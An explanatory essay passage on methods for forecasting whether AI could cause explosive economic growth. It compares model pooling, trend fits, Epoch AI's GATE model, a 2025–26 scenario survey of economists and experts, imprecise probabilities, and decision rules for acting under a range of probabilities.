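In *Dynamic prediction pools*, Del Negro, Hasegawa and Schorfheide (2016) study a forecaster who has two rival DSGE models and no single best one. Only one includes financial frictions, obstacles that make borrowing more expensive for firms when lenders are worried. That model also uses the gap between the interest rates on medium-grade company bonds and on US government bonds, which widens when investors are nervous.

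*Combining Models for Forecasting and Policy Analysis* (2015), a post by the same three researchers on the Federal Reserve Bank of New York's blog, Liberty Street Economics, compares the forecasts each model would have made during the financial crisis, on 10 January 2009, when official output figures ran only to the third quarter of 2008. The model without frictions missed the collapse. The model with frictions predicted output in the fourth quarter of 2008 as well as a leading panel of professional forecasters did, and also predicted the slow recovery and low inflation that followed.

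Between 1992 and 2011, the simpler model forecast better for long calm stretches, and the model with frictions forecast better mainly in the dot-com bust and the financial crisis. Del Negro and colleagues therefore combine the two in a linear pool. They treat the weight as an unknown that drifts over time, and they update their estimate of it each quarter as growth and inflation figures arrive.

Bayesian model averaging never discounts a small lead built up in calm years, so the model with frictions could enter a crisis with almost no weight. A dynamic pool, whose weight drifts over time, relies less on old scores, so it can recover faster. Using only information available at the time, it stayed close to the accuracy of the better model for most of the period, including the crisis.

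A commenter on the post objected that the weight had swung too few times for anyone to trust a prediction of the next swing. The criticism is fair and more serious for AI, since growth has not swung even once. A dynamic pool could help forecasters notice an acceleration after it started. At present it would have only quarterly scores from a period of ordinary growth, which are little help in judging a growth model with AI workers.

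### A trend model with one more parameter

The simplest single model for AI-driven growth is a trend fit that allows the growth rate to change with the size of the economy. Let *Y* be world output, and let

growth rate = *s* × *Y*^*h*,

where *s* and *h* are constants to estimate. If *h* is zero, growth is exponential. If it is positive, growth is super-exponential, and if it is negative, growth slows as the economy gets larger. The standard and explosive stories then become two values of the same parameter.

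Davidson describes a curve of this kind, a "power law" that fits estimates of GWP back to 10,000 BCE and in which output becomes infinite by 2047. In a power law, the number of years left until that date equals 1/(*h* × the current growth rate). The curve implied growth of about 7% when Davidson wrote in 2021, so *h* must be about 0.55. Each doubling of output then raises the growth rate by nearly half.

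A fit to modern data puts *h* near zero rather than 0.55. At 3% a year, world output has grown about 35-fold since 1900, so with *h* = 0.55 growth should now be about seven times as fast as it was then, and it is not. For growth to rise from 3% today to 30% by 2100, *h* would have to be about 0.4, but at that value the growth rate would already have quadrupled since 1900.

A forecaster could now use the λ method and treat the long record as the theory. In a simplified illustration with λ = 0.5, the long record gets one third of the weight and the modern data two thirds, so

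*h* = 1/3 × 0.55 + 2/3 × 0 = 0.18.

With that value, growth in the single model reaches 30% around 2190, and the model gives explosive growth by 2100 practically no probability. A linear pool with the same weights gives it a probability of about one third, because the pool puts one third of the probability on the power law, under which growth passes 30% around 2040.

The two answers differ because the λ method treats theory and data as two imperfect measurements of the same number. That makes sense for the link between this quarter's growth and the next quarter's, where the truth probably lies between the two estimates. It makes much less sense if a feedback loop either operates or does not. Hardly anyone believes that the loop has been running at one third of its strength, as the blended *h* implies.

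Steel distinguishes two ways for a Bayesian to keep a model simple. One pulls every coefficient towards zero but leaves it in the model, much as the λ method pulls coefficients towards a theory. The other gives some probability to a coefficient being exactly zero, which suits a loop that may be absent. A forecaster could give *h* a one-third probability of being 0.55 and a two-thirds probability of being zero, but this single model would produce the same forecast as the linear pool.

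*h* also can't be constant. A constant 0.55 doesn't fit the twentieth century, and a constant zero leaves out what AI might do. If AI workers restart the loop, *h* was near zero while only people could do the work and becomes positive once machines can. The model therefore has to include this change, which requires a description of how AI develops.

### GATE, a model of the mechanism

*GATE* (2025), a model from the research organisation Epoch AI, is a detailed attempt at such a description. It has three parts, and each feeds the next:

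- AI development turns spending on chips, data centres and research into "effective compute", the amount of calculation available to AI adjusted for better software.
- Automation turns effective compute into the share of work tasks that AI can do, and into the number of AI workers available to do them.
- The wider economy turns AI workers, people and ordinary capital into output. Part of the output pays for more AI development, which closes the loop.

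In the first part, software improves according to

growth rate of *S* = θ × *S*^(−φ) × *R*^*a*,

where *S* is software efficiency, *R* is research spending and the other symbols are constants. If φ is positive, each gain makes the next one harder. The ratio *a*/φ then has the same role as *r* in Erdil and Besiroglu's equation, the percentage by which technology ends up higher when research effort is 1% larger. Hardware follows an equation of the same form, with the difference that better software improves every existing chip and better hardware improves only new ones.

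In GATE, the loop need not lead to an explosion, because the model includes bottlenecks from tasks that AI does less well, extra costs for building chip factories quickly, energy limits, and an optional input, such as land, whose supply is fixed. It also assumes a single planner who invests to maximise the value of people's consumption over time. This removes the need to guess how AI companies will compete, but nobody actually makes decisions this way.

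GATE is grounded more in data on computing than in data on past economic growth. For example, it uses current chip prices. An Nvidia H100 costs about $30,000 and can do about 3 × 10²² calculations a year, or about 10¹⁸ a year per dollar. It also cites studies finding that the computation needed to train an AI system to a given standard halves every 9 to 16 months. But to keep the model simple and easier to compute, it leaves out productivity growth unrelated to AI. Most economists use that growth to explain the steady 2%. GATE therefore models the mechanism without the trend, and the power law does the reverse.

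Someone could add ordinary productivity growth to GATE and require the result to reproduce the past century's growth. Jones and Tonetti do something like this in their own model. Davidson describes a general trade-off in which a model that explains more of its inputs has more potential to explain the world but is more ambitious and easier to dispute.

Even a model that includes both trend and mechanism would need a weight on the growth model, in the form of a prior on one of its parameters. GATE's users choose values for quantities such as the computation needed to automate every task. If they think there is a 20% chance that the true value is low enough for explosive growth by 2100, and that nothing else would cause it, their forecast gives explosive growth by 2100 a 20% chance. GATE has an optional feature in which investors are unsure about this quantity and revise their beliefs as AI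 develops, but someone still has to supply the investors' initial beliefs.

An advantage of using a single model is that people can argue about how much computation automation needs by looking at AI systems, whereas it is hard to know what evidence would settle whether "the growth model" deserves a weight of 20% or 40%.

### Forecasting a regime nobody has seen

Macroeconomists can trust λ because they re-estimate it with each new quarter of data and can see within a few years whether their forecasts improved. But the estimate only measures how well the theory has described the economy so far, and that economy does not yet include AI workers.

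This could mislead in either direction. Suppose a growth model explains the years since 1900 very well because it has a good account of education and investment, but also contains an untested guess about AI workers. The data would favour a high λ, and the guess would gain undeserved credibility from the fit of the rest of the model. GATE leaves out ordinary productivity growth, so it would probably describe the twentieth century badly and get a low λ, even if its account of AI were exactly right.

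Del Negro and Schorfheide faced a smaller version of this difficulty when they tried to forecast the effects of a change in US monetary policy. Many economists think that after 1979, under Paul Volcker and then Alan Greenspan, the Federal Reserve raised interest rates more aggressively when inflation rose. A VAR fitted to earlier data can't predict the effects of such a change, because people change their behaviour when policy changes, a point known as the Lucas critique. Del Negro and Schorfheide used data up to mid-1979 and raised the DSGE model's parameter for the central bank's response to inflation from 1.1 to 1.8. They assumed that the DSGE model's errors would stay the same under the new policy, so the corrections from the old data still applied.

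With the higher value, the predicted variability of inflation was close to what happened after 1982, while the lower value tended to overstate it. The predictions for interest rates were less accurate, and the method missed the fall in the variability of output growth, which may have had other causes. They admit that this was not a pure forecast, since they took 1.8 from studies of the later period.

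The predicted effect of the new policy grew with λ. At λ = 0 the model predicted no effect, because it used only data from before the change. Real data from the old regime therefore pull the forecast towards that regime, whether or not they are relevant to the new one. If a growth forecaster applied the method to AI, λ would largely determine the size of the predicted acceleration, and there is no record of growth under advanced AI to help choose λ.

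The 1979 case was also easier than the AI case. The Federal Reserve had already been responding to inflation and began to respond more strongly, so earlier data contained evidence about how the economy reacts to interest rates. Past growth data contain no comparable evidence about how the economy reacts to AI workers.

Researchers can get regular feedback on some parts of the mechanism. Chip prices, research spending and software efficiency change quickly enough for them to re-estimate GATE's AI development module every year. The share of tasks that AI can do is harder to measure, but researchers can check it as new systems come out. The step from automated tasks to total output will remain the least tested, because a bottleneck in the last few tasks might not appear until AI can do nearly all the others.

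## Forecasting growth separately for each AI scenario

Nobody knows which tasks AI will still be unable to do in 2030 or 2050, or how much those tasks will hold the economy back. These are separate questions, and a forecaster can take them one at a time. The method is to divide the future into scenarios for AI progress, give each a probability, forecast growth in each one, and add up the results:

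overall growth = the sum over scenarios of (probability of the scenario × growth in that scenario).

The probability of explosive growth can be calculated with a sum of the same form. Davidson's tree does this, splitting mainly on whether a virtual worker arrives by 2080.

### Weighting worlds instead of models

The sum looks like a linear pool of models, but its weights are probabilities of events, such as AI being able to do most office work by 2030, and people will eventually find out whether those events happened. The weights in a linear pool of models concern whether each model is right, which may never become clear.

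The two approaches coincide when each model applies in exactly one scenario. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose AI has a 25% chance of becoming able to replace workers. A growth model gives explosive growth a probability of 60% if that happens, and a trend fit gives it 0.1% in any case. A forecaster who trusts the growth model completely in the first scenario, and the trend fit in the other, gets

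0.25 × 60% + 0.75 × 0.1% = about 15%.

The weights on the models are then the probabilities of the scenarios. Suppose the forecaster gives the growth model only a 50% chance of being right even if AI can replace workers. The probability then falls to about 7.6%. A mixture of models with a 12.5% weight on the growth model gives the same answer, but that weight combines a judgement about AI (25%) with a judgement about economics (50%). Keeping the two separate shows which one new evidence should change.

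### A survey with three scenarios

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela et al., 2026) used this approach in a survey that ran from October 2025 to February 2026. The respondents were 69 economists, 52 people who work on AI in industry or policy, 38 "superforecasters" (people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts) and 401 members of the American public. The survey took eight hours on average, and only about 3% of the experts contacted completed it. The economists who completed it were younger and more often European than those invited, but reweighting their answers by experience and region made little difference.

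They described three possible states of AI at the end of 2030:

- **Slow:** AI is a capable assistant. It writes literature reviews as well as a capable PhD student and handles half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person a day.
- **Moderate:** AI is an effective collaborator. It can do almost all freelance software jobs that take five days, and robo-taxis can drive anywhere a person can.
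- **Rapid:** AI surpasses people in most cognitive and physical tasks. It can shorten years of research to months or days and outdo every freelance software engineer and paralegal, and robots can help in any home or factory.

The scenarios describe what AI can do, and an ability counted only if AI could do the task as cheaply and reliably as people do today. Respondents judged for themselves how widely firms would use AI with these abilities. They also gave the probability that a panel of experts would pick each scenario as the best match for reality.

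| Average probability | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 38.6% | 47.4% | 14.0% |
| AI experts | 38.1% | 45.9% | 16.1% |
| Superforecasters | 45.0% | 42.4% | 12.6% |
| Public | 40.8% | 41.0% | 18.1% |

The growth questions were about average US growth over 2025–29 and 2045–49. Accounts of the study give different figures for the rapid scenario. The abstract of the latest version of *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), from May, gives growth of "around 4%", which matches the median for 2045–49 among economists and AI experts combined. Economists alone gave 3.5% for those years and 3.3% for 2025–29.

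### Rebuilding the economists' forecast

For 2025–29, the median economist forecast growth of 2.0% a year in the slow scenario, 2.6% in the moderate one and 3.3% in the rapid one. Weighted by the economists' average probabilities, these give

0.386 × 2.0% + 0.474 × 2.6% + 0.140 × 3.3% = 2.47%.

The economists' stated overall forecast was 2.5%, which is consistent with their forecasts for the separate scenarios. This consistency is weaker evidence of careful reasoning than it would otherwise be, because Karger and colleagues checked each person's answers for conflicts and invited people to revise them.

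The sum also shows that the probability of rapid progress has little effect on these economists' overall forecast. Without the rapid scenario, their average would be about 2.3%, only one percentage point below their forecast for the rapid one. Raising its probability from 14% to 50% would therefore add only about 0.35 points to overall growth. A separate panel of economists, who answered a shorter version of the survey in February 2026, gives some support for this. Their median probability of rapid progress was 20%, compared with 10% in the main survey, but their median overall forecast for 2025–29 was also 2.5%.

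The same calculation for 2045–49 works less well for one group.

| Growth a year, 2045–49 | Slow | Moderate | Rapid | Weighted sum | Stated overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.0% | 2.8% | 3.5% | 2.6% | 2.5% |
| AI experts | 2.6% | 4.0% | 5.3% | 3.7% | 3.0% |
| Superforecasters | 2.2% | 2.6% | 4.0% | 2.6% | 2.5% |

The AI experts' scenario forecasts, weighted by probability, add up to more than their stated overall forecast. This need not be a mistake, because the rule for adding up scenarios holds for averages and the respondents gave medians. For example, someone who expects growth of 20% with probability 16%, and of 3% otherwise, has an average forecast of 5.7% but a median of 3%. A median forecast can therefore look ordinary even when respondents take the possibility of much faster growth seriously.

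### What the forecasters disagree about

The economist Tom Cunningham argued in 2025 that people who disagree about the economic effects of AI mostly disagree about how capable it will become. To test this, Karger and colleagues fitted a bell curve to each economist's forecasts and combined the curves, so that the variance reflects both how unsure each economist was and how far the economists differed. They then divided the variance of growth in 2025–29 into four parts.

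| Share of the variance | Each forecaster's own uncertainty | Disagreement between forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Within a scenario | 78.7% | 16.1% |
| Between scenarios | 4.9% | 0.3% |

Only about 5% of the variance lies between scenarios, and a rough check by hand gives the same figure. Two outcomes with probabilities *p* and 1 − *p* that lie a distance *d* apart have a variance of *p*(1 − *p*)*d*². With a 14% chance of the rapid scenario and a gap of about 0.97 points, this is 0.14 × 0.86 × 0.97² ≈ 0.11. That is about 5% of the total variance, which is about 2.23 (the square of a standard deviation of 1.49 points).

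Most of this 5% exists because each economist is unsure which scenario will happen, not because economists disagree with each other, although Marginal Revolution's blog post *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* quotes a description of it as "attributable to disagreement about AI capabilities themselves". Differences in the probabilities economists give the scenarios account for 0.3%, compared with 16.1% for differences in their growth forecasts within the same scenario. If one economist gives the rapid scenario a probability 20 points higher than another does, that makes their overall forecasts differ by only about 0.2 points.

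The evidence therefore favours the view that the disagreement is about economics, at least among these respondents, and the other groups show the same pattern. But the share of variance between scenarios is small partly because the economists expect very capable AI to add only a percentage point to growth. If they had kept the same probabilities and all expected 30% growth in the rapid scenario, about 98% of the variance would lie between scenarios. Karger and colleagues give a similar invented example, in which one forecaster gives rapid progress a 40% probability and expects 8% growth if it happens, while another gives it 10% and expects 6%. Both expect growth near 2% otherwise, and 89% of the variance lies between scenarios.

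Some of the disagreement that the method attributes to economics may be about AI instead. The rapid scenario has no upper limit, so one respondent may imagine AI that barely meets its description while another imagines AI far beyond it. The scenario also combines progress in software and robotics. Karger and colleagues accept both points but think the effect is small, because most people who departed from the descriptions did so in the same way, assuming faster progress in cognitive work and slower progress in robotics.

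The problem is more serious for 2045–49, because the scenarios describe AI only up to 2030. Two economists who agree that progress will be slow until then can still disagree about whether AI will be able to replace workers by 2045. The decomposition would count this as disagreement within a scenario, even though it is about capabilities.

### The growth model inside each scenario

Respondents who forecast growth separately for each AI scenario still have to choose between a trend fit and a growth model, because they have to decide how an economy with very capable AI would behave. They were not asked which model they used.

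The economists' written reasons suggest that most of them started from the trend. They pointed most often to electricity, cars and personal computers, which took decades to raise productivity. They also mentioned an ageing population, trade wars, and shortages of energy and chips. According to *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study, some doubted that a developed economy could sustain growth of 10% or more because none ever has. People whose growth forecasts were in the top fifth reasoned more like growth modellers and expected AI to produce scientific breakthroughs that outweigh such obstacles.

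The survey displayed past growth prominently next to the questions, which may have pushed respondents towards the trend. Karger and colleagues suggest that respondents may have stayed too close to past growth. If so, their forecasts gave the trend fit extra weight that no respondent consciously chose.

An explicit growth model can give very different results than a survey of economists. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) runs one model of the US economy under three scenarios, without assigning them probabilities. In the extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030 and growth reaches 15% a year. The model leaves out rapid advances in robotics, and faster research contributes little to the result. In the survey's rapid scenario, AI also surpasses people in most physical tasks, yet the median economist expected growth of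 only 3.3%.

These figures are not directly comparable, because 3.3% is an average over five years and 15% is the rate reached at the end of the period. Korinek and colleagues also specify how widely firms use AI, while the survey left that to the respondents. Slow adoption is a good reason to expect modest growth before 2030, but a weaker reason to expect the 3.5% that economists forecast for 2045–49, when firms would have had 15 years or more to adopt AI that was already as cheap and reliable as people. Defending that forecast requires a lasting constraint on growth, such as the few tasks in the rapid scenario that AI still can't do, or a political barrier.

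Researchers who work with growth models have tended to move the other way. In *AI and explosive growth redux*, Epoch AI's researchers report that simulations with GATE led them to think explosive growth could occur in a wider range of scenarios than they had expected. They accept that GATE leaves out some bottlenecks, but worry that adding bottlenecks until the results look reasonable would mean choosing the answer in advance. Asking respondents to forecast growth within a scenario has a similar weakness, because they can adjust the forecast until it looks reasonable without saying which mechanism stops growth from rising further.

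In 2030 a panel could decide which of the survey's three scenarios came closest. Researchers could then score the scenario probabilities and the growth forecasts for that scenario, but not the growth forecasts for the other two. If progress turns out to be slow, nobody will learn whether 3.3% was a good forecast for rapid progress, which is the number that matters most in the dispute over explosive growth.

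### The chance of very fast growth

No group's median growth forecast came near 30% in any scenario. The highest was the AI experts' 5.3% for 2045–49 under rapid progress, although a quarter of them expected 10% or more. Economists' forecasts varied less, with half between 3.0% and 4.5%.

The combined distributions give some information about the extremes.

| Chance that US growth averages above 10% in 2045–49 | In the rapid scenario | Overall |
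|---|---|---|
| Economists | 5.0% | 0.9% |
| AI experts | 10.4% | 1.4% |
| Superforecasters | 5.6% | 0.4% |
| Public | 7.4% | 0.8% |

Karger and colleagues capped the distributions at 10%, so growth of 11% and 40% count the same in the table. The cap stops a few extreme answers from dominating the variance, which is sensible for measuring disagreement but removes detail that a forecast of explosive growth needs. The two columns are also slightly inconsistent. Superforecasters gave the rapid scenario a 12.6% probability, and 5.6% of that is 0.7%, so this scenario alone contributes more than their overall 0.4%. One likely reason is that a bell curve fitted to someone's overall forecast cuts off the small chance of very fast growth that they would allow if asked directly about rapid progress.

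The survey also asked respondents only for their 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles, which can hide a small chance of explosive growth. Suppose an economist thinks rapid progress would bring an 8% chance of 30% growth, and otherwise expects a bell curve centred on 3.5% with a standard deviation of two points. Their three percentiles would be about 1.0%, 3.7% and 7.5%. The median economist's actual answers for 2045–49 were 1.0%, 3.5% and 7.0%. A bell curve fitted to either set gives 30% growth practically no chance, so we can't tell from the survey whether an economist dismisses explosive growth or gives it an 8% chance.

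An economist who gave the survey's median answers would put the chance of growth above 7% in the rapid scenario at 10% or less. With a 14% chance of that scenario, rapid progress by 2030 can add at most 1.4 percentage points to their probability of explosive growth in 2045–49. Davidson gave explosive growth a 60% chance if a virtual worker arrived, but he allowed until 2080 for the arrival and until 2100 for the explosive growth. An economist could give the survey's answers and still think explosive growth in the 2070s fairly likely.

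## Giving a range or scenarios instead of one number

All the methods so far produce a single probability, and each requires someone to supply a weight or a prior. Some philosophers and forecasters conclude that a forecast should instead give a range, or a set of scenarios without probabilities.

### When no evidence fixes the weights

A single probability doesn't show how much evidence supports it. If one coin has landed heads in about half of a hundred tosses, and another has never been tossed and may be heavily biased, most people would give heads a 50% probability for both, with good evidence for the first figure and none for the second. Similarly, a 30% probability of explosive growth could come from a long record of similar cases, or from weighting two models equally because nobody knew how to choose between them.

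The philosopher Isaac Levi thought that declining to give a number could be a considered judgement rather than indecision. In a 1985 passage reproduced in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities*, he wrote that with some kinds of evidence "making a numerically determinate judgement would be unwarranted and arbitrary".

Treating all possibilities as equally likely is still arbitrary, because the resulting probabilities depend on how the forecaster describes them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) sets out an argument of this kind by Jake Chandler, which also applies to growth. Suppose a forecaster knows only that growth late in the century will be between 2% and 30% a year, and treats every rate in that range as equally likely. Growth above 10% then has a probability of 71%. But if the forecaster instead treats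 every doubling time from about 2.6 years (30% growth) to 35 years (2% growth) as equally likely, that probability is only 14%.

The list of possibilities may also be incomplete. Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, discusses a model in which AI destroys humanity only if four safeguards all fail. If each has an even chance of failing, the probability is 6.25%. One more safeguard that nobody has thought of, with the same odds, would halve that figure, and four more would cut it to 0.39%. Grossi argues that nobody can put a sensible number, or even a range, on the unknown part. A growth forecaster who allows for the chance that neither model is right has the same difficulty.

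A linear pool can imply something that none of its forecasters believes, such as that two events are correlated. Suppose one forecaster gives a financial crisis and a major war a probability of one third each, another gives them two thirds each, and both think the events are independent. The average of their probabilities that both events happen is 5/18, or about 28%. If the events were independent under the averaged forecast, it would be 1/2 × 1/2 = 25%. This is less of a problem if the weights are probabilities that each forecaster is right, because a war would then be evidence for the more pessimistic forecaster, which would make a crisis more likely.

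Defenders of single probabilities rightly point out that a precise forecaster still treats the two coins differently, since ten heads in a row should change the forecast for the untested coin a lot and the forecast for the tested coin only a little. But a reader who sees only "30%" can't tell how much new evidence would change it. Many people also prefer the tested coin even for a single bet, and this reply doesn't justify that preference.

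### A set of probabilities

An imprecise probability is a set of probability distributions used in place of one. Philosophers sometimes describe the set as a committee in which each member has a complete and exact opinion. The lower probability of an event is the smallest probability that any distribution in the set assigns to it, and the upper probability is the largest. When evidence arrives, each distribution is updated separately by Bayes' rule.

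In the running illustration, explosive growth has a probability of 0.1% under the trend fit and 60% under the growth model. If a forecaster thinks any weight on the growth model between 10% and 50% is defensible, the pooled probabilities at those two weights, about 6% and 30%, become the lower and upper probabilities of explosive growth. The probability that growth does not explode then ranges from about 70% to 94%, because the weight that makes explosive growth most likely makes its absence least likely.

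The two lower probabilities, 6% and 70%, add up to 76%. The missing 24 points measure how much the evidence leaves open. With a single probability, this gap is always zero, even when the evidence is incomplete.

The middle of the range has no special status. A forecaster who thinks 18% is more credible than 7% is already weighting the committee members and could average them. The ends of the range also depend on judgement, because somebody has to decide that a weight of 10% is defensible and 5% is not. People may find it easier to agree on that than on an exact weight.

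Sometimes the range comes from what the models leave out. Suppose a forecaster gives the trend fit, the growth model and "something else" a weight of one third each, but has no idea what "something else" implies. The probability of explosive growth under "something else" could be anything from 0% to 100%. If the trend fit and growth model together contribute 20 percentage points, the combined forecast is between 20% and 53%.

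### Belief and plausibility

*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), proposes a related way to report what the evidence leaves open, though it deals with AI catastrophes rather than growth. It defines "belief" as the strength of the evidence for a claim, and "plausibility" as one minus the strength of the evidence against it.

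Lohn's simplest example is a six-sided die of which you have seen only three sides. One has a star and two are blank.

| Question | Reasoning | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| How much evidence is there for a star? (belief) | One side certainly has one | 1/6, about 17% |
| How likely is a star? (probability estimate) | One of the three visible sides has one | 1/3, about 33% |
| How far could a star still be possible? (plausibility) | Only two sides certainly don't have one | 4/6, about 67% |

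In this case belief and plausibility are also the lower and upper probabilities of a set, because the die could have from one to four stars. The estimate of 1/3 assumes that the hidden sides resemble the visible ones.

Lohn suggests asking experts for their certainty that an event will happen, their certainty that it won't, and their ignorance, with the three adding up to one. For the die these are 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6. The answers can show the source of a disagreement. In one study, a group worried about AI put the probability of an existential catastrophe at 0.25 and a sceptical group put it at 0.001. Lohn shows that both groups could be equally certain that a catastrophe will happen (0.0005). The worried group would then have almost no evidence either way (0.998 ignorance), while the sceptics would have strong evidence against a catastrophe (0.4995). The study did not include the questions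 needed to check this.

The method separates doubt about a model from confidence in its rival. Lohn lets an analyst discount an expert who is only partly reliable and count the rest as ignorance. If the growth model is treated as an expert with 20% reliability, its 60% probability of explosive growth becomes a belief of 12% and a plausibility of 92%, because only 8% counts as evidence against. A linear pool with a 20% weight on the growth model also gives 12%, but as a single probability, because the other 80% of the weight goes to a trend fit that gives explosive growth almost no probability. The range from 12% to 92% better describes the view of someone who doubts the growth model without trusting the trend fit.

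Combining several experts is harder. For example, one expert might be 15% certain of a catastrophe and another 20%, with both otherwise certain that there won't be one. Dempster's rule discards the part where they conflict and rescales the rest, so belief and plausibility are both 4.2%. Yager's rule counts the conflict as ignorance, which gives a belief of 3% and a plausibility of 32%. A forecaster who uses this method to avoid choosing weights therefore still has to choose a rule. If the experts are instead ignorant about everything they aren't certain of, both rules give a belief of 32% and a plausibility of 100%. Lohn accepts that such varied results are an important shortcoming and warns that, when evidence conflicts, belief and plausibility may no longer be bounds on a probability.

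### Scenarios without probabilities

The best-known scenarios for long-run growth are the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways, five storylines for the world to 2100 with figures for population and income. Climate researchers use them to project emissions. The researchers who built the pathways did not assign them probabilities.

Researchers had already disagreed about whether to attach probabilities to an earlier set of emissions scenarios. In 2001 the climate scientist Stephen Schneider objected that policymakers need to know how likely each outcome is, and will guess if experts don't tell them. Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who had worked on the scenarios, replied that nobody can estimate probabilities for social change as scientists do for natural systems. Leaving out probabilities also makes it hard to see when a set of scenarios is too narrow. Christensen and colleagues used their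 growth forecasts to estimate a chance of more than 35% that greenhouse gas concentrations would exceed those in the most severe climate scenario then available. Other researchers have since called that scenario unlikely, and the stated probability makes it clear that they disagree.

The AI scenario sets of 2025 and 2026 mostly follow the climate example. The think tank CFG used the pathways as one of its models for *The future of AI*, whose five scenarios run from a new "AI winter" to an intelligence explosion. Korinek and colleagues gave growth rates for their three scenarios but no probabilities. In the OECD working paper *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) describe futures in which AI progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. They conclude that the evidence isn't strong enough to discount any of the four, and the experts they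 consulted had little confidence in their ability to predict the rate of progress. The OECD paper's scenarios cover what AI can do, so a forecaster would still need a growth model for each.

The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), written for British officials, does not estimate how likely its scenarios are. In "Slow Burn" AI adds little to the economy, in "Augmented Growth" the economy booms, and in "Take-Off" growth is substantial but many people lose their jobs and AI systems pose severe risks. The office developed its method for choosing scenarios in 2023, for an earlier set. It took five major uncertainties with two extreme outcomes each, which gives 32 combinations, and discarded the implausible ones. Experts then voted for the five most diverse and informative of the remaining 13. A reader therefore can't infer the probability of fast growth by counting the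 scenarios that have it. The office also says that the real future will mix elements of several scenarios, so probabilities for the five would not have to add up to one.

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) has used both approaches. *World Economic Outlook, April 2026* gives one central forecast of world growth, 3.1% in 2026 and 3.2% in 2027, and lists a reassessment of hopes for AI productivity among the downside risks. *Global Economic and Financial Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Barhoumi, de Carvalho and colleagues, 2026), a staff note from the same month, compares two five-year scenarios that both assume rapid progress in AI but differ in how fast firms adopt it. The contrast is partly due to the horizon, since the IMF can check its forecast for next year within two years and has decades of past errors to learn from.

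### Choosing with a range

Anyone who must act on a range of 6% to 30% needs a decision rule. In this illustration with invented costs, a finance ministry that relies on wage taxes is deciding whether to prepare for the possibility that machines will generate most income. It can do nothing, draft a standby law, or overhaul the tax system now.

| Option | Cost if growth explodes | Cost if it doesn't | Expected cost at 6% | Expected cost at 30% |
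|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 100 | 0 | 6.1 | 30.1 |
| Standby law | 40 | 5 | 7.1 | 15.5 |
| Overhaul now | 10 | 20 | 19.4 | 17.0 |

A cautious ministry could choose the option with the lowest worst-case expected cost over the whole set. The worst-case costs are 30.1 for doing nothing, 15.5 for the standby law and 19.4 for the overhaul, so it would draft the law. The weakness of this rule is that the choice depends only on the most extreme members of the set. If the forecaster allowed weights on the growth model up to 70%, the upper probability would be 42%, the worst-case cost of the standby law would rise to 19.7, and the ministry would overhaul the system at once. The forecaster may have given little thought to whether the upper limit should be 50% or 70%.

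Levi's rule, which he called E-admissibility, keeps every option that is best for at least one probability in the range. Doing nothing is best below a probability of 7.7%, the standby law from there to 33%, and the overhaul above 33%. The range doesn't extend above 33%, so the rule eliminates the overhaul, and the ministry has to choose between the other two on other grounds.

Robust choice looks for an option that does reasonably well everywhere. The standby law never costs more than about 1 above the best option for any probability in the range, while each of the others can cost more than 13 above it. Barhoumi and colleagues recommend policies of this kind, which perform well across many scenarios. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report, compare the problem with defence planning, where officials prepare for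 an attack they think unlikely without first agreeing on its probability. They add that a plan should name the observations that would reopen it, such as AI systems completing software projects that take several weeks, or automating more than half of AI research. (Language models wrote most of the report's first draft, which the RAND researchers then checked and revised.)

The range also shows how precisely the ministry needs to estimate the weight on the growth model. A probability of 7.7% corresponds to a weight of about 13%, so the ministry only has to settle whether the weight is above that, not whether it is 20% or 40%.

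Rules for making decisions with a range of probabilities can go wrong when decisions come one after another. The philosopher Adam Elga describes two bets on a coin of unknown bias. One loses 10 on heads and wins 15 on tails, and the other does the reverse. A person with no idea of the bias may refuse each bet when it comes, but accepting both guarantees a gain of 5. Elga concluded that rational people should have exact probabilities. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he later acknowledged that some decision rules for ranges do forbid refusing both bets. Other philosophers think refusing both can be reasonable. The problem also shrinks as the range narrows. If the bets were on explosive growth instead of heads, a probability range of 6% to 30% would be narrow enough to justify accepting the bet that loses if explosive growth happens and refusing the other.

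### Does a range really avoid the weights?

In the example, a ministry that drafts the standby law acts like somebody who puts between 13% and 55% on the growth model. Because that range is wide, the choice doesn't show that the ministry secretly had a number in mind, contrary to critics who argue that every choice implies a weight and that a forecaster who withholds one is hiding it. Being undecided also differs from thinking two options equally good. If a person thought two careers exactly equally good, a small bonus from one employer would settle the choice, but a person who can't decide between them usually still can't after the bonus is added.

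The criticism is stronger when the choice is a matter of degree. A pension fund deciding what share of its money to put into AI companies has to settle on a figure, and given the fund's aims, that figure determines the weight quite closely. A range can still describe the evidence, but the fund has to go beyond it to act.

Readers may also treat one scenario as the forecast. With three scenarios, the middle one looks like the prediction, and even with only two, a label can have the same effect. Barhoumi and colleagues write that there is no single "baseline" AI future, but they call their slower scenario "baseline diffusion". Readers don't always choose the middle scenario. In 2020 Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters complained that many climate studies had presented the most severe emissions scenario as "business as usual", although it had become increasingly implausible. An even number of scenarios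 and neutral names may help, but rough probabilities would be more direct, because without them readers have to guess how likely each scenario is, and they usually know less than the scenarios' authors.

Wide sets of weights also respond slowly to evidence. If the set includes every weight on the growth model from 0% to 100%, no evidence will narrow it, because a weight that starts at 0% or 100% stays there. Philosophers call this belief inertia. A narrower set does respond. The early sign from the discussion of Bayesian weights had a 40% chance of appearing under the growth model and 10% under the trend fit. If it appeared, weights of 10% to 50% would become 31% to 80%, and the probability of explosive growth would rise from 6–30% to about 18–48%. The whole range would move up, but it would also get wider.

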